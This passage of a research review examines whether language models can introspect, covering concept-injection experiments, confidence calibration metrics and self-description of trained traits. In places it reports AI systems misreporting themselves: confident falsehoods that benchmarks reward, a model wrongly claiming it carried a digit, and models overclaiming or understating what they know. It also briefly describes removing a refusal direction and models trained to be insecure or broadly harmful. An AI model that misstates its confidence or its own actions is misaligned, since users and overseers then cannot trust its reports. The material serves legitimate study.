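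Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect *that* something has changed without detecting *what*, and then guess. On this account, they guess right mainly because the injection keeps pushing their words towards the concept while they write. Three further experiments tested this:

- The researchers made the model say the injected concept, such as "Bread", before the question. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by no more than 11.4. The visible word helped more with naming the thought than with detecting it.
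- They stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply. It detected injections almost as often as before, but when the injection was in the middle or later layers, it mentioned the concept much less.
- They counted how many words Qwen wrote before it named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was in an early layer and about 43 when it was in a later one. A model that had known the content when it detected the change would have had no reason to take longer over the right answer.

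This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who can be aware of a response but make up its cause. But the account does not fit every result. When a concept was injected into Qwen's earlier layers, stopping the injection before the reply did not significantly change how often the model mentioned the concept. Continued injection can't explain how the content reached the reply, so some of it must have survived in the activations from the prompt.

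### Content that the model's answer leaves out

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect an injected concept after the injection ends. A language model stores some of its activations for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The researchers injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection and asked the model whether it detected a thought in its previous message. They had fixed the wording of the exchange in advance, so the text couldn't reveal the concept and any evidence had to come from the stored activations.

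The researchers measured the probability of "yes" as the next word instead of waiting for a reply. They also tried adding to the prompt a document that explains how a transformer can access its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper.

| | No document | Document about machine introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" without an injection | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Probability of "yes" after an injection | 0.3% | 39.9% |
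| Information about which concept it was | 0.61 bits | 1.05 bits |

Without the document, the model almost always denies the injection, but there is evidence of it in earlier layers. The researchers used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Between layers 58 and 62 of the network's 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their larger models. On trials where a model answered no, the middle layers favoured "yes" over "no" ten to a thousand times as much as on control trials.

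The last row of the table shows how well the model identified which concept had been injected. The researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and used the logit lens to read which number it favoured. They then calculated the mutual information, which is how much the model's choice reveals about the injected concept. Choices unrelated to the injection would score 0 bits, and perfect choices would score log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The best of 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

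This seems to refute Lederman and Mahowald, since a model can hardly favour "programming" on a shuffled list if it has no information about the content. They reply that the experiment shows only that the injection's effects persist. If the concept of programming is still active, the model may favour "programming" for that reason alone, without having registered that anybody injected it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also report that under the prompt where the model had the most information about the content, its yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. Qwen3-235B could often report an injection whose content it couldn't name, while the related model in this experiment carried the content but couldn't report the injection. Evidently, either ability can occur without the other, and neither result shows a model noticing a thought in the ordinary sense.

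Detection also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The document about introspection raised accuracy in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but cut it from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B. The Qwen model did best when the prompt asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and included meaningless filler text, reaching 84% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. A model might answer the salience question correctly just because the concept is active, so the high score is weaker evidence of detection than it appears. Because results vary so much with the prompt, no single detection rate, including Lindsey's 20%, measures how much a model can detect.

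### A circuit that holds back a "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues, with Lindsey as an adviser, looked for the parts of the network that produce these answers. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, and traced what happened between the injection at layer 37 and the answer.

The model's default "no" comes from "gate" features late in the network, which are most active when nothing unusual is happening. Hundreds of thousands of weak "evidence carriers" sit just after the injection point, and each becomes more active as the activations move in a particular direction. Some respond to specific subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and others to things like interjections in informal text. Together they suppress the gates, and once the "no" is weak enough, the model reports detecting a thought.

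The researchers tested this by changing the gates' values. When they reset the 200 strongest gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from an injection trial into a run with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Doing the same to the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" made almost no difference in either case. This is evidence against the idea that injections simply push the model towards "yes".

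In another test, Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept vector from another, then injected the result and its reverse separately. If detection depended on a single direction that promotes "yes", at most one of the two could trigger it. For pairs of easily detected concepts, both did in 23.3% of cases. The circuit seems to respond to unusual activity in many directions, as an anomaly detector would. They also found that naming the concept relies on largely different, later parts of the network, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's division between detecting and naming.

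Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and about as often after an injection, so its answers did not show whether a thought had been injected. To find out which stage of post-training makes the difference, the researchers tested public snapshots of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, from different points in its training. Training on example replies did not help. The ability to detect injections appeared with the next stage, direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The researchers then ran this kind of training themselves on 5,000 pairs. Pairs from any single subject area were enough to produce the ability, but it did not appear when the researchers shuffled which reply in each pair was marked as preferred.

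These experiments don't explain why learning to prefer one reply to another should give a model a way to detect tampering. Part of the explanation may be that a model can't show that it detects injections until it has learned to say no when there isn't one. But the gates' characteristic response to injections was also much weaker before post-training, so the training appears to have built some of the detection mechanism too.

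Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and researchers can remove much of this behaviour by deleting one direction from the activations. In Gemma, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. A small trained addition to the activations raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used in its training, with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues believe that this addition mostly makes the model more willing to report what it already detects, because the layers at which injections work best stayed much the same. If so, models' refusal to claim any inner states, which developers may have encouraged out of caution, makes them less accurate about the one internal event that researchers can check.

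### Mistaking an odd prompt for an injected thought

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that injection experiments test for privileged access, but they argue that introspection in the strong sense also requires second-order computation. This means the model's report has to come from a representation *about* another of its representations, with a content such as "my answer was a guess". Using activations to produce an answer isn't enough, because a network uses them for everything. For example, nobody says a model is introspecting when it uses its activations to classify a film review as positive.

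Lindsey's yes-or-no question indirectly tested much the same requirement, the last of the four criteria for an introspective report. But in Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are always both true or both false. A model that responds only to unusual states would therefore give the same answers as one that represents its activations as altered.

To distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated text, Singh and colleagues added a kind of trial they call "gaslight". The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to it, but the researchers leave its activations unchanged. They first offered the models two answers, an injected thought or nothing, and then added a third, manipulation of the text.

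When given two answers to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, like Claude, detected a fair share of injections and gave very few false alarms on normal trials. However, they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. Neither answer described an odd prompt, which might excuse the error, but the models did no better when a third answer did. Llama then performed close to chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, the model in which Macar and colleagues found their circuit, also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and failed with three.

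A defender of machine introspection could argue that an instruction to obsess about bread also changes a model's activations, so a model that reports an injection is right that its state is unusual and wrong only about the cause. People constantly make that kind of mistake, and no one concludes that they can't introspect. This is a fair reply, but it makes the reports weaker evidence of introspection. A network trained to predict text can be expected to respond to text that doesn't fit, and if the same response explains its reports of injected thoughts, the reports may show little more than an ability to detect that something is odd. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar confusion in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which did about as well when the prompt wrongly told it that researchers had retrained its weights. It apparently couldn't tell what kind of intervention it was detecting.

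Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expect developers could train a model to tell the two interventions apart. Even that would not satisfy their second-order condition, because a model could learn to recognise the typical pattern of an injection without representing its own states as such. Conversely, a person could have real insight into a thought without knowing where it came from. To establish second-order computation, researchers would need experiments in which the two explanations predict different answers, and would then need to find the separate process inside the network. Singh and colleagues cite the work on evidence carriers and gates as a first step, but so far it has found only a detector.

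### The models that outsiders cannot test

In a December 2026 review, Shiller reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models and found other explanations for much of the apparent introspection. Shiller also examined how accurate answers relate to the denials of mental states that models make because they identify as AI. Shiller reached no definite verdict, but concluded that these complications generally weaken the case for introspection, at least for anyone who doesn't assume from the start that training is likely to produce it.

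The review has a gap that independent researchers cannot fill. To inject a concept, a researcher has to write numbers into the middle of a running network, but the companies with the leading models let customers send only text and other ordinary inputs. Only the developers can therefore test the models that look most promising. Lindsey, an Anthropic employee, experimented on Anthropic's models, while Singh and colleagues could not run their gaslight trials on Claude because they lacked this access. Lindsey did find that Claude models could tell an injected concept from a sentence they were reading, but the sentence was unrelated to the concept and didn't tell the models to obsess about anything.

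Claude might pass where Llama and Qwen failed. Small models showed a bias towards "yes" that Lindsey did not find in Opus 4.1, so size or training clearly makes some difference. Shiller argues that, since ordinary explanations account for similar behaviour in open models, researchers with special access now have to show that their own models are different. To run the gaslight test, Anthropic would need to add only one more kind of prompt and one more answer option.

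## Does stated confidence show self-knowledge?

Stated confidence is one of the few self-reports that outsiders can test on the leading models. Anyone can ask Claude how sure it is of an answer, whereas only Anthropic can inject a concept into it. With enough questions whose answers are known, outsiders can easily check whether a model is right nine times in ten when it gives 90% confidence.

A model's accurate confidence might come from self-knowledge, or it might come from recognising hard questions. Similarly, a teacher who has never met a pupil can often predict which exam questions that pupil will get wrong, because most pupils get the same ones wrong.

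### Calibration and what it misses

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of answers it gets right. Researchers usually summarise this as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps so that larger groups count for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|,

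where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 50 of them and gets 40 right, which is 80%, so the gap is 0.10. It gives 60% on the other 50 and gets 30 right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

If a second model gives 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time, all its answers fall into one group with a gap of zero, so its ECE is also zero. Matching its stated confidence to its overall accuracy is enough for a perfect score, but because that confidence never varies, it doesn't help in deciding which answers to double-check.

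AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The Brier score is sensitive to both calibration and ranking. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prefers it to the expected calibration error (ECE), partly because the ECE changes with the number of confidence groups used to calculate it.

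| | 90% or 60% confidence | 70% confidence every time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ranking (AUROC) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.210 |

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. Fleming and Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014) gives the example of a shy person who rates every answer as a low-confidence guess. These ratings show bias, a general tendency towards low or high confidence, but they don't show that the person lacks insight. Sensitivity is the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads a user to misread a confidence score, whereas a score with no sensitivity carries no information.

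Sensitivity also depends on how good someone is at the task. A person who guesses blindly between two options is right half the time by luck, and no amount of insight could pick out the lucky guesses. Fleming and Lau therefore recommend a measure called meta-d′. It builds on d′, which expresses how well a person can tell two things apart, such as a faint signal and plain noise. For any d′, signal detection theory predicts how well a perfect self-monitor's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect self-monitor would need to match the separation that a person's confidence achieves.

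Fleming and Lau call the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ metacognitive efficiency. If both are 2, the ratio is 1, and the person's confidence draws on all the evidence behind the decision. If d′ is 2 but meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio is 0.7, which means that 30% of the evidence was lost before the confidence judgement.

This reasoning assumes that the task stays about equally difficult, so that changes in accuracy and confidence come from inside the person. Question sets for language models usually mix easy and hard items. A model that recognises the hard ones can appear to monitor itself well, and dividing meta-d′ by d′ doesn't remove the problem. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measures efficiency differently, as the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the model's confidence removes. The least accurate model tested did best on this measure, which the ECE would not have revealed.

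### Four sources of confidence

A language model's output probabilities are the most direct source of evidence about its confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave Anthropic's early models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability they assigned to each lettered option. The largest model, with 52 billion weights, was well calibrated across many subjects, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The result depended on the format, since replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. Post-training also distorted the probabilities, though a simple temperature adjustment largely corrected them.

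Output probabilities are harder to use when a model writes its own answer. A model that is certain about the first US president may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so a low probability for either doesn't indicate doubt. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model its proposed answer and measuring the probability it gave to that answer being true. Larger models judged their answers more accurately, and they improved further when shown several other answers they had produced to the same question.

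Many companies don't release their models' output probabilities, so outsiders often ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead. The model generates this percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may reflect how people write about confidence as much as the model's own uncertainty. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) summarises earlier findings that stated percentages cluster between 80% and 100%, take only a few distinct values, and favour the model's first answer.

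Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compares this with Koriat's theory that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 models took a graduate economics exam five times. When they answered without explanations, they scored 0.86 for stability, where 1 means the same answer all five times, but only 55% of their answers were right.

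The remaining source is a trained predictor. Researchers record which questions a model gets right, then train a small component to predict this from the model's activations. Kadavath and colleagues trained one that estimates, before the model proposes an answer, the probability that the model knows it. A predictor trained on trivia partly predicted which arithmetic, story-completion and coding problems the model would get right, though its percentages were poorly calibrated on those problems. Its estimates also rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the prompt, even though they had trained it only on questions without documents.

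A model trained to predict whether it can answer a question may have learned only how hard the question is in general. "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested this by comparing two models of roughly equal ability with different pretraining text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting what it knew than what the other knew. This was the right comparison to make, though the effect was small and the models are now very old.

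### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines more closely what such training teaches. The researchers trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers read it from a trained component at the end of the network. The test questions came from categories left out of training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

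The researchers compared the predictions with two quantities. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its consistency is how far it concentrates its probability on one option, whether right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when a single option gets all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

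The models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy before training (0.04 on average), but the correlation was 0.73 after training. Some of that gain may come from measuring confidence with a trained readout instead of a number the model writes.

On science and medicine, the trained predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy, even though the researchers had trained the models only on accuracy. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions on medical questions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The largest errors came on questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option, because it predicted that it would probably be right. On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and the same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

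Yax and colleagues suspected that arithmetic was different because its test questions closely resembled its training questions. The models had trained on easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication, and the test was easy multiplication. So they tested every model on all five question sets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked their accuracy on arithmetic but tracked consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on all five sets. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions followed consistency more closely when a question was less like the training data.

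Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training. It remained when the researchers moved the readout to the middle of the network, so the models weren't simply copying it from the final output probabilities. Accuracy tracking largely disappeared there.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person metacognition, because the model reads its own state, in this case how settled it is on an answer. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, because the model learns its record on familiar kinds of question much as an outside observer would. Consistency tracking is the one that generalises, and its signal comes from inside the model, which is encouraging for the view that models can monitor themselves.

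Models may struggle to catch their own confident errors. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it as consistently as a true belief, so checking for consistency can't distinguish the two. A learned record of past mistakes could help if the model has already got many similar questions wrong, but it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar subject. Yax and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be unable to detect such errors. People may have the same problem, since Caziot and Mamassian found in 2021 that their confidence in what they perceive follows self-consistency more closely than accuracy.

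These were small models that could not reason before answering. A model that works through a problem may run into a contradiction, and one that searches the web may find the right answer. In either case, it has evidence it didn't have when it made its first judgement.

### Why guessing pays

Poorly calibrated confidence could also result from what developers reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training.

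Pretraining produces some false answers even if the training text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but it can't infer a person's birthday from their name. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that a pretrained model's rate of false answers should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated as a predictor of text. A model can therefore give plausible dates the right overall probability and still attach a false date to a particular person.

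Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting doubt. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that always signals its uncertainty correctly, and developers who choose between them by score will pick the one that guesses.

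The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives a real example. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also made far more errors, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right should answer when p − (1 − p)L is above zero, which means when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With a penalty of 3, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. They tried this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero,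 which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The incentive argument convincingly explains why models guess. It explains less well why a model asked for a percentage would give 98% instead of 80%, because accuracy benchmarks don't score the percentage. The penalty experiment can't show whether the models misjudged their chances or judged them well and kept guessing from habit. If they learned such a habit from benchmarks, their stated confidence would be a poor guide to what they can detect about themselves.

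### People and models compared

*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* compared people with GPT-4 on several kinds of task. GPT-4 was more accurate, but people's confidence followed changes in their accuracy much more closely, and people's metacognitive sensitivity and efficiency were higher and steadier. In the first study of *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people and chatbots made weekly predictions. ChatGPT was better calibrated than the people, who were slightly underconfident, while Google's Bard was marginally overconfident. Neither people nor chatbots were good at telling their right predictions from their wrong ones. The chatbots made few predictions in that study, and the models in both papers are now old.

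ConfidenceBench tested newer models. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model can't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had Brier scores of 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. This shows that a model can match a person on such a test, but one volunteer doesn't represent people in general. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than random guessing with a constant 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was newer than several models that beat it.

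### Leading models on harder questions

Claude Opus 4.6 looks far worse calibrated on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult expert questions. It answered 34% correctly with a calibration error of 46%, according to figures published in February 2026 by Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam. In the same figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 46% correctly with an error of 50%, and GPT-5 Pro 32% with an error of 49%. The exam's measure of calibration error gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Some of its official answers may also be wrong, which would make models look more overconfident than they are. Even so, two models that were among the best calibrated on another set of questions were badly overconfident on this one, evidently because they did not lower their confidence enough for harder questions. Scale AI publishes calibration errors but ranks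 models by accuracy, the kind of incentive Kalai and colleagues criticise.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave nearly all its answers with 90% to 100% confidence. In that range, its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. When the researchers buried the relevant evidence, the figures were 98.4% and 81.4%. Because Sol gives almost the same number every time, it is close to the imaginary model that always gives 70%, except that Sol's number is also too high. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more widely varied confidence scores.

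Research mathematics gives a more interesting result because nobody can look up the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. The researchers excluded 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model then spent almost three weeks on the problems.

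The system solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions. The calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time. However, it was better at ranking the problems, with a ranking score of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with a limited budget would therefore have done well to start with the problems it rated most likely to be solved, while ignoring the percentages themselves.

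Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a promising reduction for a complete proof. It gave one conjecture a 90% chance, then got stuck on inequalities it couldn't prove. The exact ranking score could easily have been different, because there were only nine successes and several were closely related.

### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

Models can also understate what they know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a problem in finance. Analysts often test whether a model can forecast by giving it past events, but the test is worthless if the model already knows what happened. Some analysts therefore ask the model what it knows.

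The researchers collected 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, interest rates and other economic figures between 1999 and 2026. In one prompt, the model had to pick the right value from a few options. In another, each option appeared twice, once with a claim to know the answer and once with an admission of guessing. The researchers measured accuracy only on figures that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. Choosing at random would give about 27% accuracy.

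| Model | Facts it got right | Facts it claimed to know | Right when it claimed to know | Right when it said it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct figure, $55.51, from four options. Across all the share price questions, it was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the answers. The multiple-choice format may explain part of this gap, because someone who couldn't recall a share price might still recognise it, and could honestly say they didn't know it. But a strict reading of "know" can't explain why Qwen3.5-9B claimed to know far more than it did.

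The claims carry some information. All four larger models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know, even among facts from the same period. GPT-4o's claims were the most informative, although GPT-5 knew much more.

The models' claims of knowledge also didn't always end where their knowledge did. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after the middle of 2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer gives December 2023 as the end of its training data. Qian and colleagues conclude that models stop claiming knowledge at the date they believe is their cutoff, rather than where their memory runs out. The size of the gap depends on how one defines the end of knowledge. A different threshold changed it from one quarter to six for GPT-4o, but for Llama it stayed at six or seven.

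In a further test, the researchers told models to assume that it was the month before each event and to answer as they would have then. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. A single sentence in a prompt can therefore almost eliminate a model's claims to knowledge with little effect on its accuracy. The model may only have been doing as it was told, since nobody can know next month's share price.

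### Knowing oneself or knowing which questions are hard

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 50 right, but never the same ones. Someone who knew only how hard each question was for models in general would give both models a 50% chance on every question. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate either model's right answers from its wrong ones. To do that, you would need to know something true of one model and not of the other.

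Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for this kind of knowledge in 20 models. They took six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming, and asked each model whether it could answer each question, yes or no. On the factual sets, the models largely agreed on which questions were harder and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they switched from "yes" to "no". When two models disagreed about a question, the one that said "yes" was nearly always the one that said "yes" more often overall.

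The researchers then compared pairs of models on questions that one model predicted it could answer and the other predicted it couldn't. They measured whether the first model did better, on a scale where 0 means no relation. The average for general knowledge was 0.037, and even this small relation disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as its own.

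One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, because models of equal accuracy appeared able to identify which problems suited them. But the effect was significant only when a model trained to reason was paired with one that was not, and the reasoning models were often solving the problem while deciding whether they could. Trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether you can solve it, but it gives the model little private information, because anyone who could read the attempt could judge it too.

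In a separate test, Moran and Whiting asked individual models the same confidence question 20 times. In six of seven cases, the combined opinion of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated answers did. An average of many judges is usually more accurate than one judge, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison in pairs. The result agrees with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than other models' answers about themselves did.

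A yes-or-no answer could miss a model's sense of its own strengths, however, if that sense is too weak to turn a "yes" into a "no". Moran and Whiting also found signs that models don't use all the information they produce. On three of the six sets, a simple program that counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's own verdict did. The small advantage in Kadavath's experiment also came from a trained predictor rather than from anything the models said.

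How much self-knowledge a model needs to state its confidence well depends on the test. It can achieve a low calibration error just by knowing roughly how often it is right on questions of that kind, and it can rank a mixture of easy and hard questions well if it can recognise the hard ones. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra may have ranked the conjectures as it did because some would have been easier for any strong mathematician. To find out, researchers could ask another model of similar ability to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving each one. If those estimates predicted the nine solutions equally well, the ranking would be no evidence of self-knowledge.

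A model needs self-knowledge to state accurate confidence when a question's difficulty doesn't predict whether it will answer correctly, as when equally capable models fail on different questions. That self-knowledge could come from its past record, as it did for Yax's models on arithmetic, but anyone who had seen the model's results could know the same thing. Monitoring requires the model's confidence to depend on what is happening as it answers, and the best candidate so far is the consistency signal. An outsider can estimate a model's consistency by asking it the same question many times. A model that gets the same information in one pass needs less computation, and Song and colleagues require this kind of advantage for privileged access. The model would also have to predict its own consistency better than a similar model could.

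Researchers can hold difficulty constant by giving a model the same question repeatedly, at a temperature high enough that it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the model's confidence is lower on the failures, the question's difficulty can't be the reason. But the model might still be judging the finished answer as it would judge anyone's, and Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that whether a given answer is correct is a question about the world. To test for self-knowledge, the researchers would therefore have to show the same attempts to a second, equally capable model and see whether the first model was better than the second at identifying the first's mistakes.

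## Can a model describe itself beyond the concepts it was given?

It is easy to ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, because people already have the concept of confidence and a scale for it. But a network may also have states that nobody has described. Researchers have shown that models can apply familiar words to new facts about themselves, and that a model can say something useful about a word it has only just learned. Nobody has yet shown a model correctly reporting a state that people have no concept of.

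### Having a state, a concept of it and a word for it

People were reading bad news on their phones in bed before anyone coined the word "doomscrolling", which made the habit easier to discuss. Some of them already had a concept of the habit, because they could recognise it, tell it from ordinary reading and predict that they would sleep badly afterwards.

In a language model, the state is something in the weights or activations, such as a tendency to take risks. To have a concept of that state, the model needs an internal representation it can use to recognise and reason about it. A word is a token the model outputs. A model can have the word without the state, as when Claude said it had carried the 1 but hadn't. It can also react to a state with almost no concept of it, like the models that detected an injected thought but couldn't identify it. If a model has formed concepts of its own,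 it may have no words for them.

### Traits the training text never named

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of choices between a risky option and a safe one. The examples always favoured risk for some models and safety for others, and never labelled the options. When the researchers asked a risk-trained model to describe its approach to such choices, it answered "risk-seeking". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, who built on this study in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), note that nothing in the conversation hinted at the tendency, so the model could not have inferred it from its own choices. The safety-trained models are a useful control because a stock description of AI systems would fit only one of the two groups.

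Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments on open models. They counted as self-aware 100% of the answers from a risk-trained model, 82% of those from a model trained to write insecure code, and about 70% of the answers that a third model, trained to lead another player into saying a secret word, gave about this aim. But many of the questions asked for a single word or a number, so the models mostly had to pick a description rather than compose one.

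A model's self-description can also change back after further training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained GPT-4.1 models on data known to make a model broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions did. These ratings were accurate, though a model trained to give bad answers might call itself harmful as just another bad answer.

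The ordinary words "risky", "insecure" and "harmful" were already in the models' vocabulary. The models learned that these words apply to them, much as a person might learn from a friend that the word "stubborn" describes them.

### Preferences made of random numbers

Plunkett and colleagues wanted to test something more detailed than a one-word trait, with much the same design that Atkinson and colleagues later used. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always shopping for a flat. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each. The decision-maker chose whichever option had the higher score

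Σ ωᵢoᵢ,

where ωᵢ is the weight on attribute i and oᵢ is how much of that attribute the option has. If Macbeth's weights were +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he would want a small flat with high ceilings, which nobody would guess.

Researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without including the weights in the training data. They then had each model make 5,000 new choices and calculated from these the weights it was using, which correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

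| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's report of its own weights, compared with the trained model's actual weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences it already had, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
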